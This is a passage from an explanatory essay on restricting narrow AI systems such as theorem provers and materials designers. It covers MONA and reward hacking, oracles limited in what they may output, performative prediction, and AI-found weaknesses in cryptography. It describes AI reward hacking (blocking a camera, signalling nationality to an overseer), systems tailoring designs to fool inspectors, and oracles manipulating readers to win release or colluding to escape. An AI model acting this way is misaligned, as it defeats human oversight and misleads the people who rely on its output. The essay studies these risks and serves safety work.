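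The third setting is a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole while a camera watches. An agent that blocks the camera can push in two boxes and score twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, checked the original team's released results for this game. Ordinary training led to cheating 91.5% of the time, and MONA with a perfect overseer never did. Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with a simple one trained on examples. The best of these runs also showed no cheating, but the agent did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the perfect overseer. These runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original runs, and as Heath notes, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. The result shows that a poor overseer can make MONA useless, but not whether a poor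 overseer would also make MONA unsafe.

Safety depends largely on where the approval comes from. The safest overseer in the MONA paper predicts how it would finish the task itself and approves only steps that would help it do so. A less restrictive overseer predicts how useful a step will be if the AI carries on. Still less restrictive overseers get the prediction from a market or a research team, or run the task to completion in a simulator. The least restrictive waits for the real outcome, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. In the loan experiment, hacking returned when the overseer based its approval on the decision a frozen copy of the model made after finishing the task. The system being trained learned to signal nationality to the frozen copy.

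This is a problem for a materials designer, because the best evidence about an alloy is how it performs over years of use, and MONA can reward the designer only for what an expert foresees. The paper illustrates this loss with a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled top players until they saw where it led. Because of this loss, the paper does not recommend MONA for today's systems, whose mistakes people can usually still detect and correct. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar of Google DeepMind still list MONA as an alternative to strengthening the overseer, but most of their oversight team's effort goes into having AI systems debate each other.

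MONA also offers no protection within a single step. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah note in *MONA managed myopia with approval feedback*, a post that accompanied the paper, that the system still has every incentive to make its current step look as good as possible. The materials designer has a strong reason to win over whoever is approving today's recipe, even though it has no reason to influence next month's reviewers.

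## Effects through the people who read the output

Someone has to read an alloy's recipe before anyone can make the alloy, so builders can't protect readers by cutting them off from the system. The philosopher David Chalmers made the general point in 2010, when he considered a plan to develop advanced AI inside a simulated world from which nothing could leak. He concluded that a truly leakproof world is impossible, or at least pointless, because an AI is useful or interesting only if it affects us, and we must at least observe it. As soon as we do, information passes from its world into ours.

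Chalmers also worried about information about people reaching the AI. He expected an AI far more intelligent than people to learn from human texts how to persuade its observers to release it, even if it couldn't talk to them directly. He therefore argued that builders should keep information about people out of the simulated world, although its design would still reveal something about its designers. He doubted that these measures would contain a superintelligence permanently, but thought they could give people time to study earlier and weaker systems.

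Likewise, the builders of a theorem prover or a materials-design system need someone to read its output, but they can limit what the system knows about the reader and what it can send.

### Inspecting the work of a system that doesn't know its inspectors

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant imagine using an AGI to design a new city's mass transit system. The engineers test it in a sandbox, first on data from an invented city and then on stranger invented cities. The designs look reasonable and come with supporting arguments and measurements. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that whether to trust the system with the real city depends on whether it models humans. If it doesn't, a bad design can look good only by accident, so looking good is strong evidence of being good, but a system that models humans may fit the design to the engineers' approval as well as to the city. The engineers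 then lose what Kumar and Garrabrant call an independent audit. They compare this to a student who studies past tests instead of the material, and whose score rises faster than their knowledge.

Inspectors' approval can be much weaker evidence that a design is good if the system that produced it knows which faults they overlook. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 30 of every 100 designs are good, and inspectors approve 90% of the good ones. If the system knows nothing about the inspectors, they also approve 10% of the bad ones. They therefore approve 27 good designs and 7 bad ones, so an approved design has a 79% chance of being good. A system that knows which faults they overlook might get 80% of its bad designs approved. The inspectors would then approve 27 good designs and 56 bad ones, and an approved design would have a 33% chance of being good, compared with 30% before inspection.

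This comparison assumes that both systems are equally good at designing. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that modelling humans may be the best way to perform well at some tasks, and designing a transit system may be one of them, since its passengers are human. If knowing about people raised the share of good designs from 30% to 80%, an approved design would have an 82% chance of being good even with the deception. The argument for keeping a system ignorant of people is therefore strongest where such knowledge adds little to the quality of the work, as in proving theorems or designing alloys.

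Even when the system knows nothing about its inspectors, the audit isn't fully independent of it. When engineers find a fault, they reject the design and debug the system, but a version whose faults they miss survives. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that this biases the whole process towards designs that fool the inspectors. Suppose a team tries 20 versions that produce only bad designs, and submits one design from each. If the inspectors have a 10% chance of missing the fault in each design, they have an 88% chance of approving at least one. Kumar and Garrabrant still consider this pressure weaker than the pressure inside a system that models its inspectors. Such a system can apply its model to every design it considers, whereas engineers reject designs and debug the system much less often.

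### Proofs that a program checks

A theorem prover can avoid most of this problem because the Lean kernel, which has no psychology to exploit, checks its proofs. Nobody has to read a proof or find it persuasive. Barring bugs in the kernel, a theorem it accepts follows from the axioms, however manipulative the prover is.

A prover's effects on the people who read its output matter more when the prover is part of a larger system. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) describes computer algebra systems, which are programs that solve equations and manipulate formulas, as primitive *oracles* for mathematics. An oracle is a system that only answers questions. A flaw in a computer algebra system is not inherently risky while people use it only for mathematics. But a more general AI could exploit the flaw to give people answers that are hard to verify and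 that serve a plan of its own. Sarma and Hay therefore want researchers to connect algebra systems to theorem provers.

The kernel can't check whether a formal statement means what its reader thinks it means. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three plausible Lean versions of the standard theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. Only one is faithful. Another omits the requirement that the set be nonempty and is therefore false. The third requires only that for each point there be some point where the function is at least as large, which is trivially true because the two points can be the same.

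The reader would notice the false version because the prover could never prove it. The trivial version is more dangerous because the prover would return a valid proof at once. The reader might mistake this for a proof of the real theorem, and other people could then build on it. In a pilot study for the same paper, 19% of the formal statements that a leading automatic translator produced from graduate-level analysis differed in meaning from the originals.

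Comparing a translation with an answer key is not enough to check for this. *Beyond Compilation* (2026), which collects 227 statements from four university textbooks, notes that one statement may have several faithful translations into Lean. It also flags 18 statements as false in the source or as having lost their context when the researchers extracted them. *LeanReviewBench* (2026) tests whether AI models can judge if a Lean statement matches an informal claim, but anyone using a model this way would have to trust its judgement.

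The remaining risk is much smaller if people write the formal statement themselves and leave only the proof to the prover. A mathematician then only has to check that statement and the definitions it uses, which are a tiny part of the whole Riemann proof. The materials designer has nothing comparable to the kernel, so its builders need another way to limit what it can send.

### Choosing from a short list

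One way to limit these effects is to let the system choose only from a fixed list of answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, call this a *low-bandwidth oracle*. They assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that escaping would give it the highest possible reward, and that some message would lead its users to release it. Even then, the oracle can't send that message if it isn't on the list.

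A choice among N answers carries at most log₂ N bits of information. That is one bit for a yes-or-no answer and just under ten for a choice among 1,000 designs. A page of 3,000 letters and spaces can carry more than 14,000 bits.

The length of the list also limits how much harm the choice can do. Imagine replacing the system with a lottery that gives every answer on the list the same chance, and suppose the reader trusts the lottery just as much. The lottery gives even the most harmful answer one time in N, so for any outcome

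P(outcome with the system) ≤ N × P(outcome with the lottery)

Compared with choosing at random, a system that answers yes or no can at most double the chance of a disaster, while one that chooses among 1,000 designs can multiply it by up to 1,000 by always picking the one deadly design.

The protection therefore depends on the list. People can remove every alloy they know to be poisonous, but they also have to keep the designer from writing it, because a list of a thousand recipes can carry far more than ten bits of information.

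The limit is also much weaker over repeated use. Ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 1,024 messages. Choosing one of 1,000 designs every day for a year conveys about 3,600 bits, enough for a note of some 765 letters and spaces if somebody knows how to decode it. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore insist that the oracle care only about the reward for its next answer, so that it has no reason to spread a dangerous message over several answers.

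Using several oracles brings the problem back. In one example, the builders trust any message of up to five bits, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so an answer takes ten bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. This is safe if people can check and reward the first half before they run the second oracle. If they can judge only the complete answer, the two oracles can each supply half of a dangerous message, and both gain if it leads to their release.

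A choice from a short list still has to be scored. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest ranking the options afterwards. With 1,000 alloys, the best would score 1, the worst 0 and the others evenly spaced values in between, but the laboratory would have to test them all. For choices that are hard to judge on their own, such as which research project to fund, they suggest funding both the oracle's choice and a random one, then rewarding the oracle for the difference. A laboratory could do the same with the chosen alloy and a random one. They would even allow entirely subjective judgements, but that would give the designer a reason to choose whichever alloy on the list most impresses the judges.

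### Answers scored only when nobody reads them

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the *counterfactual oracle*, can give much longer answers. Its users ask about some quantity F that they can measure later, such as a company's profit. Once the oracle has answered, a random event occasionally hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system keeps a copy, waits for the true value of F and scores the answer. In all other cases, the oracle gets a reward of 0 and shuts down, and only then do people read what it wrote. The reward is

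R = I_E × S(F, o)

where o is the answer, I_E is 1 if the answer was hidden and 0 otherwise, and S is a scoring rule that is highest, on average, when o is the value the oracle expects. One such rule is −(F − o)².

The oracle's reward is 0 whenever people read its answer, so it gains nothing by manipulating them. It still benefits from being accurate, because its answer might be one of the few that the automatic system scores.

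The design works only for questions that people can settle without reading the oracle's answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle has an incentive to answer well only if people test the treatment when they can't see the answer. Similarly, a laboratory could make an alloy and measure its strength without seeing the prediction. But if the answer is a recipe, someone or something has to carry it out to test it, so the output affects the world even when it is hidden.

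People also mustn't ask a second oracle the same question when the first oracle's answer is hidden. If the first oracle expects them to, it will predict a world in which they have read the second oracle's answer, which may have been manipulative.

Because the oracle learns only from hidden answers, the users have to give up some answers to train it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant that avoids this. The system plans as if its readers always saw a blank screen, although they always see the answer. It has to predict how people behave when the screen is blank, which it has never observed. The paper suggests learning from occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated question, since they would have learned as little about the current question as from a blank screen.

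The oracle's most awkward limit is that it predicts what will happen if nobody reads its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. When they hid the forecast, each company earned a fixed amount. When they published it, the company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 with the forecast hidden therefore earned 7.8 when a forecast of 6 was published. With training, the network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones, so readers got the wrong number even though the oracle worked as intended.

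### Answers that change what they predict

The oracle would have to forecast 10.5 to be right about that company after publication, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. Researchers call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. According to *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), this happens whenever a model makes predictions about people.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* points out that we want a published warning to prove false because people acted on it and averted the danger. An oracle rewarded for accurate forecasts might instead word the warning so that nobody acts on it.

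Sometimes no published forecast can be right. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) describes a hypothetical government that imposes social distancing if a forecast puts the chance of many Covid-19 infections above one half. If the forecast is above one half, the government imposes distancing, infections stay low, and the forecast was wrong. If it is one half or less, the government does nothing, infections rise, and the forecast was wrong. The solution is to make two forecasts, one for each decision the government could make. Both can be correct, because neither depends on what the government decides after reading them.

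In other cases, several different forecasts would each be right if announced, which is more worrying for safety. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) gives the example of a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too, and it will affect how much effort and money everyone puts in. The true chance becomes 10% if the oracle announces 10%, and 90% if it announces 90%. Both answers are equally accurate, so if the oracle is designed only for accuracy, whatever else influences its choice between them also determines the startup's chance of success.

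*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a *Scientist AI*, a system that explains and predicts but has no goals. One part generates theories about the causes of observations, and another uses those theories to estimate the probability that a statement is true. The system keeps no memory between questions. The paper acknowledges that even such a system affects the world, because its users act on its answers, and that an AI trained for long-run accuracy might try to make the world more predictable.

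Bengio and his colleagues propose several remedies. The system learns from a fixed set of data, so changing the world can't improve its training score. The training objective has only one best answer to each question, which is meant to leave the system no choice of answer. Users can also ask the system what would happen if its answer were deleted immediately, as with the counterfactual oracle. A second copy of the system can estimate whether showing people the answer would cause harm.

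If a question assumes something impossible, it can lack a single best answer. A conditional probability is one probability divided by another, and if the assumption has a probability of zero, this becomes zero divided by zero. All answers are then equally good, which restores the freedom the design was supposed to remove. The paper proposes rejecting such questions.

The same paper suggests using the Scientist AI to generate a narrow system's training data, leaving out expertise in persuasion and hacking. The paper expects that such a system could be superhuman in its own field and still be unable to escape human control by itself, although several narrow agents with different skills might collude.

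Heitzig objects to asking about a world in which nobody learns the answer. The person asking intends to read it, so if the outcome depends on what readers believe, the answer may not hold once it has been read. His objection is right in the case of the founder, who wants to know what will happen after her investors have read the forecast. It matters little when the question is whether an alloy will crack, because reading the answer has almost no effect on the alloy.

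Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, require the system to predict the effects of its own answers. An answer q to a question should satisfy

q = the predicted probability, given that the system releases q

For the founder, both 10% and 90% meet this condition. Ordinary code outside the predictor then chooses between them using written rules that people can inspect, such as preferring the answer with the lower predicted risk of harm. The predictor never learns from the consequences of the choice.

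Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. They group all possible predictors by how well each does on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the most that training can multiply such a share. The chance is at most C × R, so if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, it would be at most one in a million. They expect R to be small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and C to be small because nothing in training rewards harm. Both arguments are plausible, but the paper doesn't measure R or C in a working system. The bound also doesn't cover honest mistakes or people who misuse accurate answers.

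Heitzig instead proposes removing the choice by having the oracle report a range. Suppose the founder's chance of success would be 40% if the oracle refused to answer, but repeated forecasts, each taking the previous one into account, would fall towards 10%. His rule gives the answer "10% to 40%", as long as people react to a range no more extremely than they would to some single figure within it. For the company in the profit experiment, it would give 6 to 10.5. The reader learns less from a range than from a single figure, and the startup's range leaves out the 90% chance of success that a confident forecast would have brought about. Heitzig offers another version that includes it, but its range runs from 10% to 90%.

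A system that stays within its domain mostly avoids these difficulties. Reading a proof doesn't affect whether the theorem is true, and predicting that a piece of alloy will be strong doesn't make it stronger. An alloy-design system's predictions start to influence the outcomes they describe if users ask it whether a manufacturer will adopt the alloy, or if a technician takes more care over a sample predicted to do well.

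### Which effects the system aimed at

An effect on readers is *aimed at* if it is part of the reason the output was chosen. The essay's effect of making the alloy reviewers less wary was aimed at, because the designer attached the essay to win approval. Breaking encryption was not an aimed-at effect of the proof, because the prover would have printed the same proof even if nobody had ever read it.

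| Measure | Effects aimed at | Effects not aimed at |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the system ignorant of its readers | Prevents deliberate persuasion, but repeated rejection can still select for output that fools inspectors | No protection |
| Machine-checked proof | Prevents false proofs from persuading anyone, but the choice among valid proofs can still carry a message | Prevents honest errors in the proof, but not the consequences of a true theorem |
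| Short list of answers | Limits them | Limits them equally |
| Counterfactual oracle | Removes the reward for them | No protection |
| Scientist AI | Training gives no reward for them | A second copy can withhold an answer if it foresees the harm |

Output that survives repeated rounds of rejection falls between the two kinds. No version of the system tried to fool the inspectors, but the output survived because it fooled them. BoMAI's room has a different gap, the incentive to influence the operator inside.

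Most of these measures can't stop a correct proof from doing harm. A short list of allowed outputs could, but only if it left that proof out, and nobody can list the proof of an open problem in advance. The Scientist AI's second copy might block it, but like an impact penalty, it would need a model of what people would do with the proof.

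## Effects through correct results that people use

A true theorem can do harm without misleading anyone if people have built something on the assumption that it is false. Much of the internet's security rests on such assumptions. In *public-key encryption*, which protects most web traffic, a bank publishes one key for scrambling messages and keeps another secret for unscrambling them. Anyone could in principle work out the secret key from the published one, but every publicly known method takes far too long. Nobody has proved that a fast method doesn't exist. In *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, Ben-Sasson (2026) describes his field as one of the more obscure corners of mathematics and points out that it protects everything people do with money online.

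If a theorem prover found a fast method for breaking the encryption that banks use, banks would have to replace that encryption, even though the prover had done only ordinary mathematics. The Lean kernel would accept its proof that the method works, and the prover would not need to persuade anyone.

### Weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption

The invented proof that breaks encryption now has a milder real counterpart. In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models in recent months. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, so the remedy is to switch to different mathematics rather than fix a bug. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin,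 2026) quotes the chief technical officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who called the discovery new and valid but saw no immediate threat.

The companies have not broken the internet's encryption, but *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that they believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. The experts cited in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

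The models tested were general ones that had not been limited to mathematics, so the episode is not evidence of how a domain-limited prover would behave. It is good evidence that mathematics contains true statements that weaken systems in use all over the world. A prover with only mathematical knowledge could find such a statement if someone gave it the right problem, and it would have no way to recognize that this theorem mattered more than its other results.

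Three US agencies had already issued a warning on 2 December. They were the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the Office of the National Cyber Director, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and helps protect American ones. The agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect some cryptography in current use, but that these "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). The NSA separately told the people who run classified and military networks to speed up their move to newer encryption. It did not say which systems the discoveries affected (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

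Cryptographers designed the newer kind, *post-quantum cryptography*, to withstand quantum computers, which could do certain calculations far faster than ordinary ones. It uses different mathematics, and Anthropic and OpenAI say their findings don't affect the US government's standards for it. Ma (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* that, on the day of the warning, the two companies and six other technology companies urged everyone to switch as soon as possible. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

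Most organisations will take longer. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant encryption from 1 January. For the rest of the federal government, Otto gives a deadline of 2030, while Matishak and Martin give 2035, with earlier deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems.

Even a completed switch to post-quantum cryptography cannot protect encrypted messages that someone has already copied, because re-encrypting the original doesn't change the copy. In a notice reproduced in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), the NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later.

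### What the companies withheld

Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They are also adding safeguards so that their models won't help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

The announcement had large effects anyway. It triggered a dramatic fall in the price of bitcoin, a currency that depends on cryptography, and prompted Google and Mozilla to speed up their move to newer encryption, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Tsai quotes a report that the owners of four bitcoin wallets, inactive since the network's first year, moved their coins to safer addresses within hours of the government's warning. All of this followed from the news that a weakness existed, which takes very few bits to convey, so a gate that limits how many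 bits a system may release does little to prevent such effects.

The companies treated another set of results differently. On 30 November Anthropic had published AI-discovered findings about *lattices*, the regular grids of points on which some of the new post-quantum standards rely, after showing them to outside cryptographers and the US government. The findings lower Anthropic's long-term confidence in one family of lattices, but an attacker would need a quantum computer far beyond anything that exists to exploit them. Otto connects the lattice papers with the government's warning, but the two companies say that the weaknesses they reported are unrelated to those papers.

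Both sets of results are mathematics about codes, and AI models helped find both. Anthropic could publish one but felt it had to withhold the other because of which codes people use today and which computers they own. Even the most exact definition of mathematics would not separate the two.

### The case against slowing down

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, according to sources cited by Geo News, although VandeHei says it is unclear whether every company complied. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argues against slowing such research. She won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography and co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

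Goldwasser supports careful disclosure of discoveries that threaten systems in use, because people need time to assess them and respond. But she distinguishes this from slowing discovery. People trust a code because many experts have openly tried to break it and failed, and AI gives those experts a new tool for attacking old codes and designing stronger ones. She also doubts that anyone can keep a mathematical discovery inside one country or a handful of laboratories. If American companies stop looking, adversaries can still find the same weaknesses. Christopher Soghoian, a security expert quoted by Geo News, likewise says "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math."

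Much of this argument depends on the baseline. The discovery has an enormous effect compared with a world in which nobody ever finds the weakness, but if a rival would have found it three months later, the main effect is that defenders get a three-month start. Geo News mentions estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones, and one of its sources says Anthropic has already lost nearly two months to the pause.

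The argument has two weak points. First, a rival who can steal the work doesn't have to repeat it, and VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials fear China could steal it. Second, three months is a short head start on a switch that will take years, and it doesn't protect messages that adversaries have already copied. Goldwasser still has the better case as long as others can find the same weaknesses, because nobody will hurry to replace a code they believe is sound. But her case here supports closely guarded research rather than the open inquiry that she credits with making cryptography strong.

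### A drug designer scored on the wrong thing

The harm from a mathematical result depends on what people have built, but a small change to how an AI model scores molecules can be enough to make it propose harmful ones. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), by Fabio Urbina and three colleagues, describes such a change. Their company used a model to propose new drugs, with a score that rewarded molecules for their predicted effect on a disease and penalised them for predicted toxicity. For a conference on the control of chemical and biological weapons, the team rewarded toxicity instead. In less than six hours, the model generated about 40,000 molecules that scored above the team's threshold. Some were known chemical weapons that had not been in its training data, and it predicted that some of the new molecules would be even more toxic.

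The team made none of these molecules. The predictions may be wrong, and anyone who wanted to use one of the molecules would still have to make it, which takes skill and often requires ingredients that governments control. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how much AI helps a would-be poisoner, but stronger evidence about domain limits.

Although the drug designer had no human model, it contained knowledge about human bodies, because toxicity is a fact about what a substance does to a body. A builder can't simply remove that knowledge, because without it the drug designer would sometimes propose poisons by accident.

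This counts against Kumar and Garrabrant's argument that a sign error in the objective does less harm in a system that knows little about people. Urbina's team in effect reversed a sign on purpose in a system that knew nothing about human preferences, and it produced a long list of probable poisons. The argument holds for a theorem prover, whose score doesn't involve anything that can hurt people, but not for a materials-design system that has learned which powders damage the lungs so that it can avoid them.

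### Later work on biological design

Research on biological design tools has since tested two kinds of limit. The first limits output at the point where a design becomes a physical object. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether an order resembles a known danger. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Bruce Wittmann and colleagues tested this software by using AI tools to redesign proteins of concern on a computer, changing the sequences but keeping the predicted structures similar. The software missed many of the redesigned versions. After its suppliers updated it, it caught on average about 97% of the versions that seemed most likely to work.

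A gate that compares outputs with a list of known dangers is weakest against a system built to invent new things. The update helped a lot, but Wittmann and colleagues made none of the proteins for this study, so the 97% figure depends on computer predictions of which ones would work.

The other kind is a knowledge limit. The builders of Evo 2, an AI model trained on the genomes of many species, left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of its training data. As they intended, the model performed poorly on such viruses. But anybody can download Evo 2 and train it further, and James Black and colleagues found in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025) that doing so could restore some of the missing ability. They tested the model's predictions about viruses, and designing a working virus is much harder.

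A limit inside a system protects the public only while the person who controls the system wants the limit. Urbina's team could change the score because the model was theirs, and they could have removed any penalty from it just as easily. The DNA companies' screening has an advantage because the customer doesn't control the software that checks the order.

### A refrigerant that met its specification

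Refrigerators in the 1920s used gases such as ammonia, sulphur dioxide and methyl chloride, and leaks sometimes killed people. In 1928 Thomas Midgley, a chemist who worked for General Motors, and his colleagues began looking for a safer gas that was stable, nonflammable and nontoxic, and that boiled at a suitable temperature. They chose a *chlorofluorocarbon* (CFC), a compound of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Midgley demonstrated it to the American Chemical Society in 1930 by inhaling some and breathing it out to extinguish a candle.

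People would send this kind of request to an AI materials designer. A laboratory can test every property on the list, and none of them refers to what anybody believes or wants. CFCs had all these properties, and they made refrigerators much safer to keep in a kitchen.

The harm came from the stability the chemists had asked for. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they last long enough to drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine atoms. A single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of molecules of ozone, the gas that shields living things from much of the sun's ultraviolet light.

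For more than forty years after chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were invented, nobody knew that they damage the ozone layer. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock detected one of them in the air all over the Atlantic, and he and two colleagues wrote in 1973 that its presence posed "no conceivable hazard". Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland explained the hazard a year later in *Stratospheric sink for chlorofluoromethanes* (1974). In 1985 three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. Governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to cut CFC production, but the Antarctic ozone layer will probably not recover until the 2060s, because the most common CFCs stay in the air for roughly 50 to 100 years.

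Human chemists did all of this, but an AI designer given the same request and knowledge of chemistry could well have proposed the same gas.

### Which rules would have caught each case

Suppose a domain-limited AI had produced each of these results. A rule *flags* a result if it would block the result or lower its score before anyone uses it.

| Rule | Weakness in encryption | Toxic molecules | Refrigerant |
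|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge limit | No | No, because safe drug design needs the same knowledge | No |
| Objective limit | No | No | No |
| Output limit | Only if the gate bars attacks on codes in use | Yes, if the gate can recognise new poisons and the user can't remove it | No |
| Effect limit | Yes, if it counts private communications | Yes, if it counts poisonings | Not for ozone before 1974 |
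| Impact penalty | Yes, if its variables include private communications | Yes, if its variables include poisonings and the user leaves it in place | Not for ozone before 1974, but possibly for saving lives |
| Control incentive | No | No | No |

The knowledge and objective limits fail in every column because each result lies well inside its domain. The prover needs only number theory, and its score depends only on whether the kernel accepts the proof. The drug designer's score depends only on a molecule's calculated properties, both before and after the team changed the score. An objective limit restricts which facts the score may depend on, but not whether higher toxicity raises or lowers it.

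The test for control incentives finds nothing because no path leads from the harm back to the score. Neither the prover's score rises when strangers read private messages, nor the refrigerant designer's when the ozone layer thins. For most purposes this is reassuring, since neither system would search for ways to cause the harm. The drug designer's changed score does reward molecules predicted to poison people, but it doesn't reward any actual poisoning, so the system has no incentive to get a molecule made, though the person who changed the score may have one.

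An output limit works better, but only with a suitable list of what it should cover. The safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI are adding cover new attacks on "widely used" cryptography. This limit is sensible, but which systems are widely used depends on what people use, so a checker that knew only mathematics couldn't apply it. An output limit for the refrigerant would have needed a list of gases that harm ozone, and in 1928 no such gases were known.

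An effect limit covers all three harms if its authors name them, but a breach can go unflagged because nobody yet knows about the harm. In the refrigerant case, a rule against damaging the ozone layer would have forbidden large-scale use of CFCs from the start, but for more than forty years nobody could have known that they were breaking it.

The impact penalty has the same problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an acceptable gas scores 1 before the penalty, the penalty's weight μ is 20, and the only variable is whether the ozone over Antarctica is unusually thin in 1985. Using the chemistry known in 1928, the designer puts the chance of this at 5% whether or not anyone makes CFCs. The measured impact R is 0, so the gas scores 1. Using the chemistry known in 1974, the designer might put the chance at 60% if people make CFCs and 5% if they don't. R is then 0.55, and the gas scores 1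 − 20 × 0.55 = −10. In the encryption example, a variable was missing from the list, but here the list includes the right variable in both years, and the designer in 1928 lacks a fact about chlorine.

The penalty might still have stopped the gas in 1928, but for a bad reason. If the variable were whether leaking refrigerators kill more than ten Americans in 1940, instead of ozone, and the chance were 90% with the old gases and 10% with CFCs, R would be 0.8 and the new gas would score 1 − 16 = −15. The penalty counts a fall in deaths as a change like any other. To allow the gas, someone would have to exempt the lives it saves from the penalty, and given what was known at the time, they would have allowed the damage to the ozone as well.

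The period over which a penalty counts effects also matters. A penalty that covered only one year would have missed the damage to the ozone layer even in 1974, because CFCs take years to reach the stratosphere. One year works much better for encryption, because attackers can use a published code-breaking method as soon as they have read it.

### Effects nobody could foresee and effects people left out

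An effect is *unforeseeable* at a given time if even the best-informed people would give it the same probability with or without the system's result. An effect is *foreseen and left out* if somebody has predicted that the result would make it more likely, but the rule doesn't count it. Adding a variable to the rule can address effects that were foreseen and left out, but not unforeseeable ones.

The weakening of encryption was foreseeable. The NSA and other agencies warned in 2023 that quantum computers would eventually break current methods. In September 2026, three months before the announcements, Pimpale's *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) warned that AI-powered mathematics might break public-key encryption. Although the companies and the US government kept the details from the public, anyone listing a theorem prover's effects that autumn had good reason to include effects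 on private communications.

The toxic molecules fall somewhere in between. Urbina and his colleagues had spent years using AI to design drugs and avoid toxicity, and they admitted that the possibility of misuse had never occurred to them. They considered it only after being invited to a conference, and then confirmed it with an afternoon's computing. They didn't need to know more chemistry to see the risk earlier. It would have been enough to routinely ask the builders of every such system what happens if somebody reverses the score.

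The ozone loss was unforeseeable for practical purposes until 1974, when it became a serious and fairly specific prediction. People acted on only part of that prediction. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978 but went on using the gases in refrigerators. There were reasons to wait, since some scientists still doubted the size of the effect and refrigerators were harder to do without than spray cans. But during those years people knew about the damage and had decided not to count it fully.

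The gases that replaced CFCs are a clearer case. Manufacturers switched largely to hydrofluorocarbons, which contain no chlorine and so do almost no damage to the ozone layer. But they trap heat, and many do so more than a thousand times as strongly as the same weight of carbon dioxide. Scientists knew this by the 1990s, and the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 listed these gases among those that warm the climate. The Montreal Protocol was written to address the recent alarm over ozone loss, and it did not restrict hydrofluorocarbons until governments amended it in 2016.

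Whether an effect is foreseeable also depends on what the system knows. The narrower its knowledge, the more of its effects it will miss, so limiting its knowledge makes it harder to limit its effects. A designer that knew only how gases behave inside a refrigerator could not have predicted the loss of ozone even in 1974, because it knew nothing about the stratosphere. Builders could reduce this problem by giving the materials designer knowledge of atmospheric chemistry and toxicology, neither of which describes human minds. But how much ozone a gas destroys also depends on how much of it people release, and so on how many refrigerators and spray cans they buy.

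When nobody can foresee an effect, people can only notice it after it starts. The scientists in Antarctica could notice the ozone loss because their station had measured ozone since the 1950s, long before anyone suspected CFCs. Overman and Bayati's method, which raises the penalty after an observed harm, would also have raised it in response to those measurements. But by the time the measurements showed the loss, the atmosphere already held enough CFCs to damage the ozone layer for decades.

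A rule that favored materials that break down soon after they escape would have worked earlier. If such a material caused an unexpected harm, the harm would end soon after people stopped making it. In 1928 this rule could have counted against CFCs without any knowledge of ozone. It would have conflicted only partly with the request for a stable gas, because a refrigerant has to last inside a sealed machine, not in the open air. Some of the newest refrigerants break down within weeks of leaking.

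## Whether the boundary must refer to people

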